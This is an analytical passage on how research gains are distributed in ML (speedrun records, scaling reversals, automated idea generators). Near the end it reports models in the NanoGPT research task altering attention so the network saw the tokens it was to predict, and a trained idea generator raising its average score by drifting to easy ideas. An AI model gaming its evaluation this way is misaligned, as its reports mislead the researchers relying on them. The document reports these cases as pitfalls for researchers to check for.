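METR used Anthropic's Claude Code to help classify the records by originality. A shallow contribution might tune a setting or switch to a new library, and a moderate one adapts a known method in a way that takes expertise. Together, these two classes produced about 21× of the 31× gain, or 89% on a log scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs such as Muon produced the remaining factor of about 1.5.

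The contest's second track uses a model with 350 million parameters. Gundlach found that the vast majority of records there improved on the previous one by a modest factor, and he takes this as support for his view that a few great algorithms matter most.

An idea can be shallow and still produce a large gain, so these readings conflict less than they seem to. METR's own example is Record 12, whose author cut the training time by 30%, mainly by moving the code to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing attention patterns efficiently. Building the tool took sophisticated work, but that work was done outside the contest. A laboratory that reserved its expensive tests for deep ideas would have missed one of the three largest gains.

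Gundlach's inference is weaker, because most gains are below average in an exponential distribution too. Many small records therefore can't show that a few large ones dominate. Gains on the second track do appear extremely concentrated. One record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, which is 93% of the log gain over the track's first eight records. But Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, set that record by scaling up the recipe from the first track. The record therefore contains the work of about 20 earlier ones, and Gundlach himself notes that its gain can't be divided cleanly among them.

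METR also classified the ideas by where they came from, and the results limit what either reading can show about new research. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7× gain, adapted ideas gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×. The first 20 records mostly caught up with published work, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions. The largest gains therefore mostly reflect how far the 2024 baseline lagged behind the literature rather than how unequal new ideas are.

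### An agent's log that includes its failures

A speedrun table omits the ideas that failed, but the log published in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) includes them. In that study, a language-model agent worked on designing an image classifier that uses attention only between its feature channels, not between positions in the image. The agent made one change at a time, trained the network, and undid the change unless accuracy improved. It tried roughly 100 changes over about ten weeks.

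The first stage used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The agent kept 23 of the 63 changes logged in this stage, and accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of 26.92 points. The first change, which added feed-forward layers to the attention blocks, gained 21.41 points, or 79.5% of the total. All the tuning of the training recipe contributed 9.6%, and each other kind of change contributed less.

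The result here too depends on the unit of measurement. Near 100% accuracy, few points are left to gain, so a late improvement adds little in points even if it removes a good part of the remaining errors. The first change cut the error rate from 30.33% to 8.92%, and all the changes together cut it to 3.41%. On a log scale, the first change therefore accounts for ln(30.33/8.92)/ln(30.33/3.41), or 56%, of the improvement. The second-largest contribution becomes a change that gained only 0.60 points, when the error rate was already below 5%.

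Even the 56% reflects the starting point more than the idea. Feed-forward layers have been a standard part of the Transformer since 2017, but the baseline's attention blocks lacked them. After many other improvements, the agent tried a deeper network without these layers, and accuracy fell by only 1.07 points. Because the layers were added before those improvements, they were credited with a gain about 20 times as large as this drop. The network also grew from 1.7 million to 5.8 million parameters during the stage when they were added, so some of the gain may have come from size.

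Without the first change, the gains in the log are distributed much like those in the speedrun. The five largest of the other 22 accepted changes account for 56% of the remaining reduction in log error, close to the 55% expected from an exponential distribution. No later stage produced another dominant gain. On CIFAR-100, the agent gained 2.03 points in total, and the best change contributed 0.77. On ImageNet, it kept two of 18 changes, which gained 0.26 points in total.

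Safdar and Saadeldin describe the result as one early idea followed by a long tail of small ones, and they caution that it comes from one run of one agent on one problem. The small gains are also uncertain, because 15 of the 23 accepted changes on CIFAR-10 gained less than 0.2 points and the team did not repeat every accepted change to check that its gain wasn't luck.

### What the records leave out

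METR warns about missing failures in its notes on the speedrun, and in a more general July note, METR (2026) says that reports of AI contributions to such contests are biased towards successes. One contributor did describe the failures behind a record. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes trying a couple of dozen separate changes with two classmates. Most made the result worse, and one cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. If every improvement had taken that many attempts, the contest's 76 improvements would have come from about 1,800 ideas, although the early improvements were probably easier to find.

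Missing failures distort the base rate P, the chance that an idea works, more than the tail index α. Adding a thousand useless ideas to a list reduces the share of ideas above any large value by the same proportion, so α stays the same. But P could fall from near certainty to a few percent. A laboratory that took both figures from a list of successes could estimate the value of a success roughly correctly and still test far too many ideas.

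Small successes also go unrecorded. djdumpling estimated that the smallest change in loss detectable with eight runs per idea was about 0.0014. Cutting 30 training steps raised the loss by 0.00375 and saved 1.64 seconds, so a change of 0.0014 corresponds to about 0.6 seconds, or 0.8% of the training time. The average late record gained only 1.4%. A contributor who ran each idea eight times would therefore miss many gains more than half as large as a typical record, or hold them back until several combined were large enough to pass the contest's significance test.

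A failed test also doesn't always mean that the idea is bad. Record 62 introduced the bigram hash embedding, which gives the model a learned signal for each pair of neighbouring tokens. In *New Record*, ClassicLarry (2026) reports that extending it to groups of three tokens didn't help, but adds that only one version failed and that in this field "negative results are close to meaningless". In the same discussion, another contributor announced that removing an older component made training faster, then found after more runs that the first result had been lucky.

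A replacement may fail because, as djdumpling points out, it has to beat a part that skilled people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. The one success was an addition. If great ideas tend to be replacements that need a lot of tuning, as a new optimizer or architecture might, a log of quick tests will record them as failures and make the tail look thinner than it is.

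A weak baseline has the opposite effect, because catching up with standard methods then counts as a large gain. If the speedrun had started from the recipe of record 5, at 15.2 minutes, its total gain would have been about 11× instead of 31×, and three of the five largest gains would be missing from the table. flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* rearranges the speedrun's ingredients into stronger baselines to allow fairer comparisons.

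The choice of contest can rule out large gains. The speedrun began with a Transformer, so it can't include the switch to Transformers, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the log gain they could explain. Its rules excluded a faster run in January 2025 because the contributor had changed the tokenizer. Its training runs are also too short for some ideas. djdumpling tried several optimizers that accumulate information slowly and found that they needed more than the roughly 1,500 steps available.

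An even narrower contest lets researchers change only the optimizer, the schedule, the starting values and a few related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by AI agents on this contest. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The lack of a large win is weak evidence of a thin tail, because no optimizer setting could have produced a gain like the Transformer's and the agents dropped some promising methods without first retuning the learning rate.

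A run of small gains does not prove that the large ones are over. Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI research system had cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That 3% gain is about twice the average for the late records, though far smaller than the gains of 2024.

### What a good estimate would need

A good estimate would start from a random sample of the ideas researchers propose, before any screening. Researchers would test each change separately, tune the new version and the baseline equally, and record every result. They would compare each idea with a fixed, strong baseline, to keep early and late ideas on the same scale, and with the current best model, to measure what the laboratory would gain now. They would also need to repeat some tests to measure the noise and remove it from the estimate, as Azevedo and colleagues did for Bing, and check the code behind the largest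 results.

Estimating the tail index precisely would require a large sample, because n in Newman's standard error, α/√n, is the number of observations in the tail only. If the true index is 3, a standard error of 0.25 requires 144 tail observations. If the tail is the top 10% of ideas, the sample must contain 1,440 ideas, nearly as many as the 1,466 experiments from Bing. Only two of the 20 early improvements in the speedrun would fall in the tail.

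The ideas would also need to cover architectures, data and training methods, because the largest gains may come from a kind of change that a narrow contest forbids. Even a complete log of ideas should also record how each test was run. In the agent's log for CIFAR-100, one rejected change shows a gain of 2.77 points, more than all the accepted changes at that stage combined. A longer training run might explain the gain, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure alone.

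Prime Intellect's *experiments-autonomous-speedrunning* comes closest to the kind of log required, with a table of about 10,000 runs and a list of those left out. Many of these runs repeat a method with a different setting or random seed, and later ones build on improved versions of earlier ones, so they can't each be counted as a separate idea. Before fitting a tail, an analyst would have to group the runs by idea and compare each idea's best tuned version with the same baseline, using new runs so that the result didn't depend on a lucky seed.

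## Whether the most valuable ideas can be recognised in small experiments

The case for lean testing assumes that a small test is noisy but right on average, so a huge effect will be visible despite the noise. This assumption is reasonable for a search engine, where a small test differs from a large one only in its number of users. But a small training run uses a smaller network and less data than a full-scale run, and either difference can change how much an idea helps.

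### Misses from noise and misses from bias

Noise can make a small experiment miss a good idea if the run is unlucky, perhaps because of its random starting values. Repeating the run and averaging the results fixes this. Bias causes a miss when a good idea is no better than the existing method at small scale, or is worse. Repeating the run then makes researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

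A bias that affected every idea equally would leave their ranking unchanged. The trouble comes from ideas whose effects change differently with scale. Let r be the correlation between ideas' true effects at small scale and at full scale, and let θ be the share of the variation in test results that comes from true effects rather than noise. If the noise is independent, the test's predictive validity is

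r × √θ.

Running each idea more times raises θ towards 1 but does not change r. Suppose r is 0.5 and the noise in one run is twice as large as the typical difference between ideas. Validity is then 0.22 with one run per idea and 0.45 with 16, and it cannot exceed 0.5 however many runs are added.

### Two loss curves that cross

In the worst case, a method that is better at large scale does worse in every small test. Suppose the loss above the unavoidable minimum is 10/C^0.05 for an old method and 31.6/C^0.075 for a new one, where C is the training compute in operations. The new method starts with a higher loss, but its loss falls faster. The two losses are equal when C^0.025 = 3.16, or C = 10^20.

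| Training compute | Loss with old method | Loss with new method | Compute-equivalent gain of new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.1× |
| 10^19 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 0.3× |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1× |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 10× |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 100× |

The last column applies to a laboratory that spends the stated compute on the new method. At 10^18 operations, the method seems to waste 90% of its compute, although it is worth 100× at 10^24.

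Any accurate test below 10^20 operations will reject the new method, even though it is the better one at larger scales. Suppose the old method is truly ahead by 0.15 at 10^18 operations, and the measured difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 0.2. The new method will then appear better by chance 22% of the time. Averaging four pairs of runs reduces that chance to 6%, and averaging 16 pairs reduces it to 0.1%, so a more careful test at this scale is more likely to reject the better method.

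Any serious small test would have favoured the Transformer over the LSTM, though it would have underrated the gain. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the loss above a minimum of 1.9 as 86.2/C^0.093 for the Modern Transformer and 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute in operations. On these fits, the Transformer has the lower loss above about 10^13 operations, which one H100 chip at full speed could perform in about a hundredth of a second. The exact crossing point is unreliable because it lies well below the range of their data.

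Their second great innovation, the Chinchilla correction, would have been much harder to spot. They derive a formula for its gain over the Kaplan rule, which gives these values:

| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5× |
| 10^18 | 1.07× |
| 10^19 | 1.01× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7× |

A laboratory that compared the two rules at 10^19 operations would have found no difference. Testing at several sizes up to that point would have been even more misleading, because the gain would have appeared to shrink toward zero. The Kaplan rule was also fitted to small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues cite later research that attributed its error partly to the models' small size.

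### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known reversal in computer vision depended on the amount of data. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied an almost unmodified Transformer to image patches. Convolutional networks have useful built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

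Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularization scored a few percentage points below residual networks of similar size. The team then trained on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million images. With 9 million images, a Vision Transformer did much worse than a residual network of about the same speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection, Vision Transformers matched residual networks with a quarter to half of the compute.

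On ImageNet, the larger Vision Transformers did worse than the smaller ones, and the advantage of size appeared fully only with the 303 million images. Tests on a fixed small dataset would have hidden this advantage, however many model sizes the team tried. The choice of small dataset matters too. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports 81.4% accuracy for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, against 92.8% for an 18-layer residual network. On a simpler dataset of digits, their scores were much closer, at 95.2% and 95.8%.

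Poor tuning explains some of the attention-based network's early deficit. It came out slightly ahead on ImageNet once Wightman and colleagues trained each kind of network with its own best recipe. A new method can therefore lose a small test because nobody has learned to train it well yet. Better settings might correct that, but more runs with the same settings won't.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reason to move on to larger datasets because Transformers for language had kept improving with scale. They also had access to a private dataset of 303 million labelled images. A group with only ImageNet could reasonably have dropped the same idea.

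### Ideas that help only small models

Ideas can also work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Keller Jordan, who runs the NanoGPT speedrun, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to work in larger models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Filtering training data may be an idea that small experiments misjudge. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text and applied five common filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models on each version, repeating the text as often as was useful. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best results with the most compute. This reversal appeared only in models with at least 330 million parameters.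 With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of ever overtaking the text from the four looser filters.

This is probably because strict filters leave so little text that a large training run has to repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes the same pattern in models trained on images with captions. Keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best at the smallest budget, but the advantage shrank as training repeated the same examples.

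Two methods can swap rank as compute grows, but this matters only if a laboratory can reach the amount of compute where they swap. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full 240-trillion-token collection could become better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations. That is more than 10,000 times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, so for now a laboratory that chooses filtering because it did better in a small test is making the right choice.

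It is often unclear whether a gain really fades with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. The advantage of the best ones, including Muon, fell from 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) found that Muon and two similar optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This second study used a rule derived from theory to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to each model's size. With the wrong rule, the gain vanished quickly.

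Small tuning errors can hide a real speedup or create a false one because loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that if loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute (0.02/0.05 = 0.4). A 2% error could therefore hide Muon's whole advantage or create a false one of the same size. Wen and colleagues made a widely used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast by changing only its learning rate, so some published 2× speedups may come from a badly tuned baseline. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run, so stopping a test early adds another bias.

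### How often small tests pick the winner

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small experiments predict larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of training data. In about 80% of all pairs of versions, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. The smaller models used roughly 2% of the compute.

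*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that this share of correct choices is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. A share of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. If the scores at both sizes follow bell curves, the correlation between them is about 0.81. A test with that correlation is good by the standards of drug discovery, and good enough to make screening more candidates worthwhile.

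The figure probably overstates how well small experiments predict results in general. All 25 versions were ordinary choices of training data for the same kind of network, and the larger runs used only about 50 times as much compute as the smaller ones. A laboratory may have to predict results at 10,000 times the compute or more. The figure is also an average over pairs, so a test could be right about most pairs but wrong about the outlier that matters most.

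Noise and bias both contributed to the wrong choices. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends of datasets cross, but could not easily tell true crossings from random variation. Better measurement removed some of the noise. On two coding benchmarks, small models almost never solve a problem, so counting correct answers was nearly useless for prediction. When the team instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, the share of right choices rose to about 80%.

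### Whether limited compute prevents discovery

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make efficient algorithms harder to discover as well as to use. If an idea's benefit grows with scale, a laboratory that can run only small experiments may see too little gain to justify the large experiment that would show the full benefit.

Forethought adds that larger experiments make the most valuable ideas easier to recognise, even when researchers implement them badly. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a poor version might beat the LSTM by 100× instead of 1,000×, an advantage nobody could overlook. In a small experiment, the same poor version might lose to a well-tuned LSTM.

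Other ideas need a minimum scale to work. Reinforcement learning for reasoning does little for a model that almost never finds a correct answer. Epoch AI suggests that both this method and training from human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, including ablations, and recorded the capacity of the hardware. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers can check them without a full training run.

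Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 ideas would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. The table shows some of his estimates.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
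| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The Transformer, probably the most valuable idea on the list, was also one of those that took the least compute to test. Testing the Chinchilla rule took about 2,600 times as much compute as testing the Transformer, which fits the earlier calculation that the rule's advantage barely shows below 10^20 operations. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Researchers may have used up the ideas whose value is visible in small experiments, or they may only have had more chips to use.

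Barnett counted the compute that researchers used, which may be more than they needed. His figures also omit failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas at scale, and he did not estimate how much each idea was worth. The largest gap is that his list contains only successes, so it can't include an idea that looked useless in small experiments and was never tested in larger ones. His results therefore show that small experiments can reveal many valuable ideas, including one of the greatest, but not how many they miss.

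### Ways to catch ideas that need scale

A laboratory can judge an idea by the trend in its results over several sizes of experiment. In the example of crossing curves, the new method's loss is 19% above the old one's at 10^17 operations, 12% above at 10^18 and 6% above at 10^19. Extending that trend correctly predicts a crossing at 10^20.

The two smaller tests add only 11% to the compute of the largest. Tuning adds more, because the laboratory has to find good settings for both methods at each size. Extending the line from these three tests to 10^22 also magnifies errors, giving a prediction with 2.9 times the standard error of a single measurement. To be reasonably sure that the new method does better there, the laboratory would have to measure the ratio of the two losses to within about 2% at each size.

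Trends are not always worth the extra compute. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better choices of dataset than a ranking at one size with the same compute. Extrapolation may not have helped because their datasets scaled too similarly. A laboratory could reserve it for changes that are more likely to alter the slope, such as a new architecture, and vary the amount of data as well as model size. Even then, a trend measured below 10^19 operations would have led the laboratory to reject the Chinchilla correction.

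A laboratory could also reserve part of its budget for larger tests of ideas that look neutral in small ones. This would catch ideas like the Chinchilla correction, but not ideas that look clearly worse at small scale, like the new method in the example. Larger tests are also expensive. If each costs as much as 100 small ones, a laboratory that runs 1,000 small tests can afford one larger test by reserving a tenth of its total budget, or ten by reserving half.

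The laboratory would also struggle to find out whether the reserve was worthwhile. If one success is worth as much as 200 of the larger tests, the tests are worth running when more than 0.5% of neutral-looking ideas work. But even if the laboratory tested 100 such ideas and none worked, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The laboratory would need to see about 600 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 0.5%.

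A good reason to expect gains at scale can help the laboratory choose which ideas get those tests. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 neutral-looking ideas works at full scale, and that researchers can give a convincing reason in advance for half of the ideas that work and a tenth of those that don't. A convincing reason then raises an idea's chance of working about fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200, which is just enough to justify a larger test if one success is worth 200 such tests.

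The drawback of relying on reasons is that they are easy to invent. Once researchers know that a convincing reason wins them compute, they will find one for more of their useless ideas. If they can find one for 40% of their useless ideas, a convincing reason multiplies the odds that an idea is useful by only 1.25. To guard against this, the laboratory can ask for a prediction that it can test with little compute. For example, if Vision Transformers trail only because they have to learn what convolutional networks have built in, the gap should narrow as the training set grows. A laboratory could check that with a few runs on 1, 3 and 9 million images before training on 90 million.

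## How automated research systems choose among many ideas

AI agents can now propose changes to a training method and write the code to test them, using very little of a researcher's time. Each test still needs compute, and a laboratory runs out of that before it runs out of ideas. The laboratory then has to reject a larger share of its ideas, so a bad rule for choosing among them does more damage.

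OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research, describes this shift. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Also in August, new security rules restricted experiments on its Astra models. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI tracked, chip use for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

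The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. It doubled about twice in two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. According to the September report, people still judged which ideas to pursue.

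### The average and the best of many draws

If a laboratory tests a hundred ideas and adopts only the best one, the quality of the other 99 doesn't affect what it gains. The laboratory should therefore judge a source of ideas by its best result, which depends on both the average quality of the ideas and how widely their quality varies.

Suppose three idea generators propose changes to a training recipe, and the effects on training speed follow bell curves. The careful generator's ideas slow training by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The bold generator has the same average but a standard deviation of 2 points. The reckless generator also has a standard deviation of 2 points, but its ideas slow training by 3% on average. The expected best of n ideas is

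average + e_n × standard deviation,

where e_n is the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve: 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Ideas tested | Best from careful generator | Best from bold generator | Best from reckless generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −1.0% | −3.0% |
| 10 | +0.5% | +2.1% | +0.1% |
| 100 | +1.5% | +4.0% | +2.0% |
| 1,000 | +2.2% | +5.5% | +3.5% |

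The careful and bold generators produce equally good ideas on average, but the bold one's best idea out of 100 is worth more than twice as much. Even the reckless generator's best idea overtakes the careful one's after about 27 ideas. A laboratory should therefore prefer the careful generator to the reckless one if it can test only five ideas, and the reverse if it can test a hundred.

Variety matters more when tests are noisy. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring of 100 ideas has an expected true effect of 2.5% with the bold generator, but only 0.1% with the careful one. The careful generator's ideas differ so little that random error mostly determines which one scores best.

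### Training an idea generator on its own results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model to propose better research ideas by testing its proposals. They built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. They used two tasks. The first, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, was to reach the lowest loss in 25 minutes of training. The second was to improve GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for teaching a small model mathematics.

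They then used those scores to train the open model Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning. Each round tested 128 ideas on the first task, with eight chips per idea, or 256 on the second.

| Task | Average score before training | Average score after training | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT (1 divided by the loss) | 0.194 | 0.246 | No clear rise |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 0.253 | 0.343 | No clear rise |

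The scoring rule helps explain why the best result didn't improve. The model could raise its average score just by proposing ideas that were easier to code, because an idea whose code failed scored 0, while the unmodified NanoGPT recipe would have scored 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched that recipe, a rise from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would account for the whole increase in the average.

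In a separate search on the same task, the best idea reached a loss of 3.141, for a score of 0.318. A change that does nothing and always runs scores 0.307. Even an idea as good as the best one would have to run successfully more than 96.5% of the time (0.307/0.318) to beat that score on average, although one successful run is enough to set a record.

The model converged on easy ideas. At the start, 51 of the 128 NanoGPT ideas in a round either replaced RMSNorm with layer normalization or averaged parameters over the course of training. By the end, 119 did. The model also thought for less time before answering, and ideas that followed long thinking had failed more often. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer answers, penalizing similar ideas and showing the model its earlier results, but saw no clear gains.

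Evolutionary search worked better than retraining the idea generator. A fixed model used the results of earlier ideas to generate new ones, with 80 ideas per round on the NanoGPT task. The best recipe reached the speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and about 2.1 for the human record. With GPT-5 as the generator, the search also beat sampling the same number of ideas independently. Results with Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, but those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off.

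The search also shows that the best result can be far from the average. Si and colleagues separated ideas that only changed existing settings from those that needed a new algorithm. The table gives the loss on the NanoGPT task, where the baseline was 3.255 and lower is better.

| Idea generator | Settings, average | Settings, best | New algorithms, average | New algorithms, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
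| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, new algorithms did worse on average than changes of settings, but the best new algorithm matched or beat the best change of settings. This is partly because the models proposed two to ten times as many new algorithms, which gave them more chances at a high score. The pattern didn't hold for Sonnet on the mathematics task, where tuning settings reached 69.4% accuracy and its best new algorithm reached 67.4%.

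### An objective that favours the best attempt

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a training method for finding one excellent solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward R. TTT-Discover instead maximises an "entropic" objective, which *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes in this form for a given starting point:

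J = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βR)).

As β approaches zero, J becomes the average reward, and as β grows without limit, J becomes the maximum. If rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to

J = average + β × variance / 2,

so β sets how much the method values variety. For the generators above, with R measured in percentage points, the careful one scores −1 + β/2 and the reckless one scores −3 + 2β. The objective prefers the reckless generator once β exceeds 4/3.

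Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no single β worked well across problems. A large value made training unstable early, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when the improvements were tiny. They therefore adjust β for each group of 64 attempts so that the weights differ from equal weighting by a fixed amount. If 63 attempts tie and one does better, whether by a little or a lot, that one gets about 31% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weighting.

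The model made 25,600 attempts at each problem, at a cost of about $500. The baseline is the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without the extra training. Lower values are better in every row.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip program, H100 (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Chip program, A100 (microseconds) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
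| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (upper bound) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (upper bound) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |

On the Erdős problem, a large number of independent attempts was enough to beat the best human result. On the chip programs, independent attempts produced code that ran far slower than the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's code ran faster than that entry. However, TTT-Discover fell short of an earlier AI result on a second autocorrelation inequality and did not beat the best human entry in another chip-programming contest. We also can't tell from the table how much TTT-Discover's objective contributed, because the method also trains the model and builds on earlier solutions, which independent sampling does not do.

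These problems suit the method because their tests measure the real goal. A computer can check a mathematical bound exactly, and the contest scores chip programs by their running time. A small training run, by contrast, is only a proxy for a large one, and bugs can inflate its result. In early versions of Si and colleagues' NanoGPT task, models repeatedly changed the attention mechanism so that the network being trained had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. An objective that gives 31% of the weight to one standout result would strongly train the model towards such a bug, so the laboratory has to check record results before training on them.

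Training for longer can also lower scores. On coding tasks with frequent, graded feedback, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps worked best. At one learning rate, the score peaked at 55.0% after the first step and then fell. The experiment used ordinary GRPO, which optimizes the average score, with only 320 attempts, so it doesn't show that TTT-Discover would fail on the same tasks.

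In *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026), a small model learns to propose high-level changes to the current solution, and a larger, fixed model applies them. Training takes less compute because only the small model is updated. The score depends on the finished solution, so a good proposal can still score low if the larger model implements it badly.

### Keeping a change only if it helps

The simplest automated systems keep a change if the score improves and undo it otherwise. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch does this with an agent that follows a person's written instructions, edits the training code and tests each edit in a short experiment. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements cut a larger model's training time by 11%.

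According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model project, and the changes carried over to a 24-layer version. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. On average, each of the 20 changes cut the time by about 0.6%, and the agent ran 35 experiments per change. In a separate run on nanochat, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List.

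When tests are noisy, this rule makes both kinds of error. Suppose the careful generator proposes 1,000 ideas and the agent tests each one once, with a random error of 1 percentage point, which is as large as the spread of the ideas.

| | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that help | 108 | 51 |
| Ideas that do harm | 132 | 709 |

The agent rejects about a third of the good ideas, and more than half of the ideas it keeps make training slower. Karpathy tested the kept changes together on a larger model, which checks whether the whole set helps. This test doesn't show which changes to remove, and it can't recover any good ideas the agent rejected.

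### Ideas that need a partner or more tuning

Some good ideas work only alongside another change, as longer training did in Bello and colleagues' image network. Such an idea can fail even a noise-free test when tried alone, so an agent that undoes every change that fails this way may never find the combination.

Testing every combination isn't practical. The 680 changes in Karpathy's run that weren't listed as improvements form about 231,000 pairs. A laboratory could instead pick the 20 most promising of these changes, which form 190 pairs, and include each change in its own random half of a series of experiments. After 40 experiments, each pair would have appeared together about 10 times. This works only if the 20 changes are compatible and fairly harmless, because one that ruins training would spoil half the experiments.

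Search methods differ in what they do with failures. TTT-Discover keeps an archive of earlier solutions and chooses which to build on by the best result each has led to so far, plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for solutions with higher scores, but it shrinks each time the method builds on a solution or its descendants. A solution it has never built on gets 10 times the bonus of an equally ranked one it has built on nine times, so a poor first score doesn't rule a solution out. In Si and colleagues' search, by contrast, the model refines and combines only ideas that beat the baseline. Its prompt may also include failed ideas, but with instructions to propose something completely different.

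An idea can also fail because of its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that ran for 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics task, but GPT-5 did so for only 42% of the same ideas. If a system scores a crash as 0, its scores don't distinguish bad ideas from bad implementations. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer agents still failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

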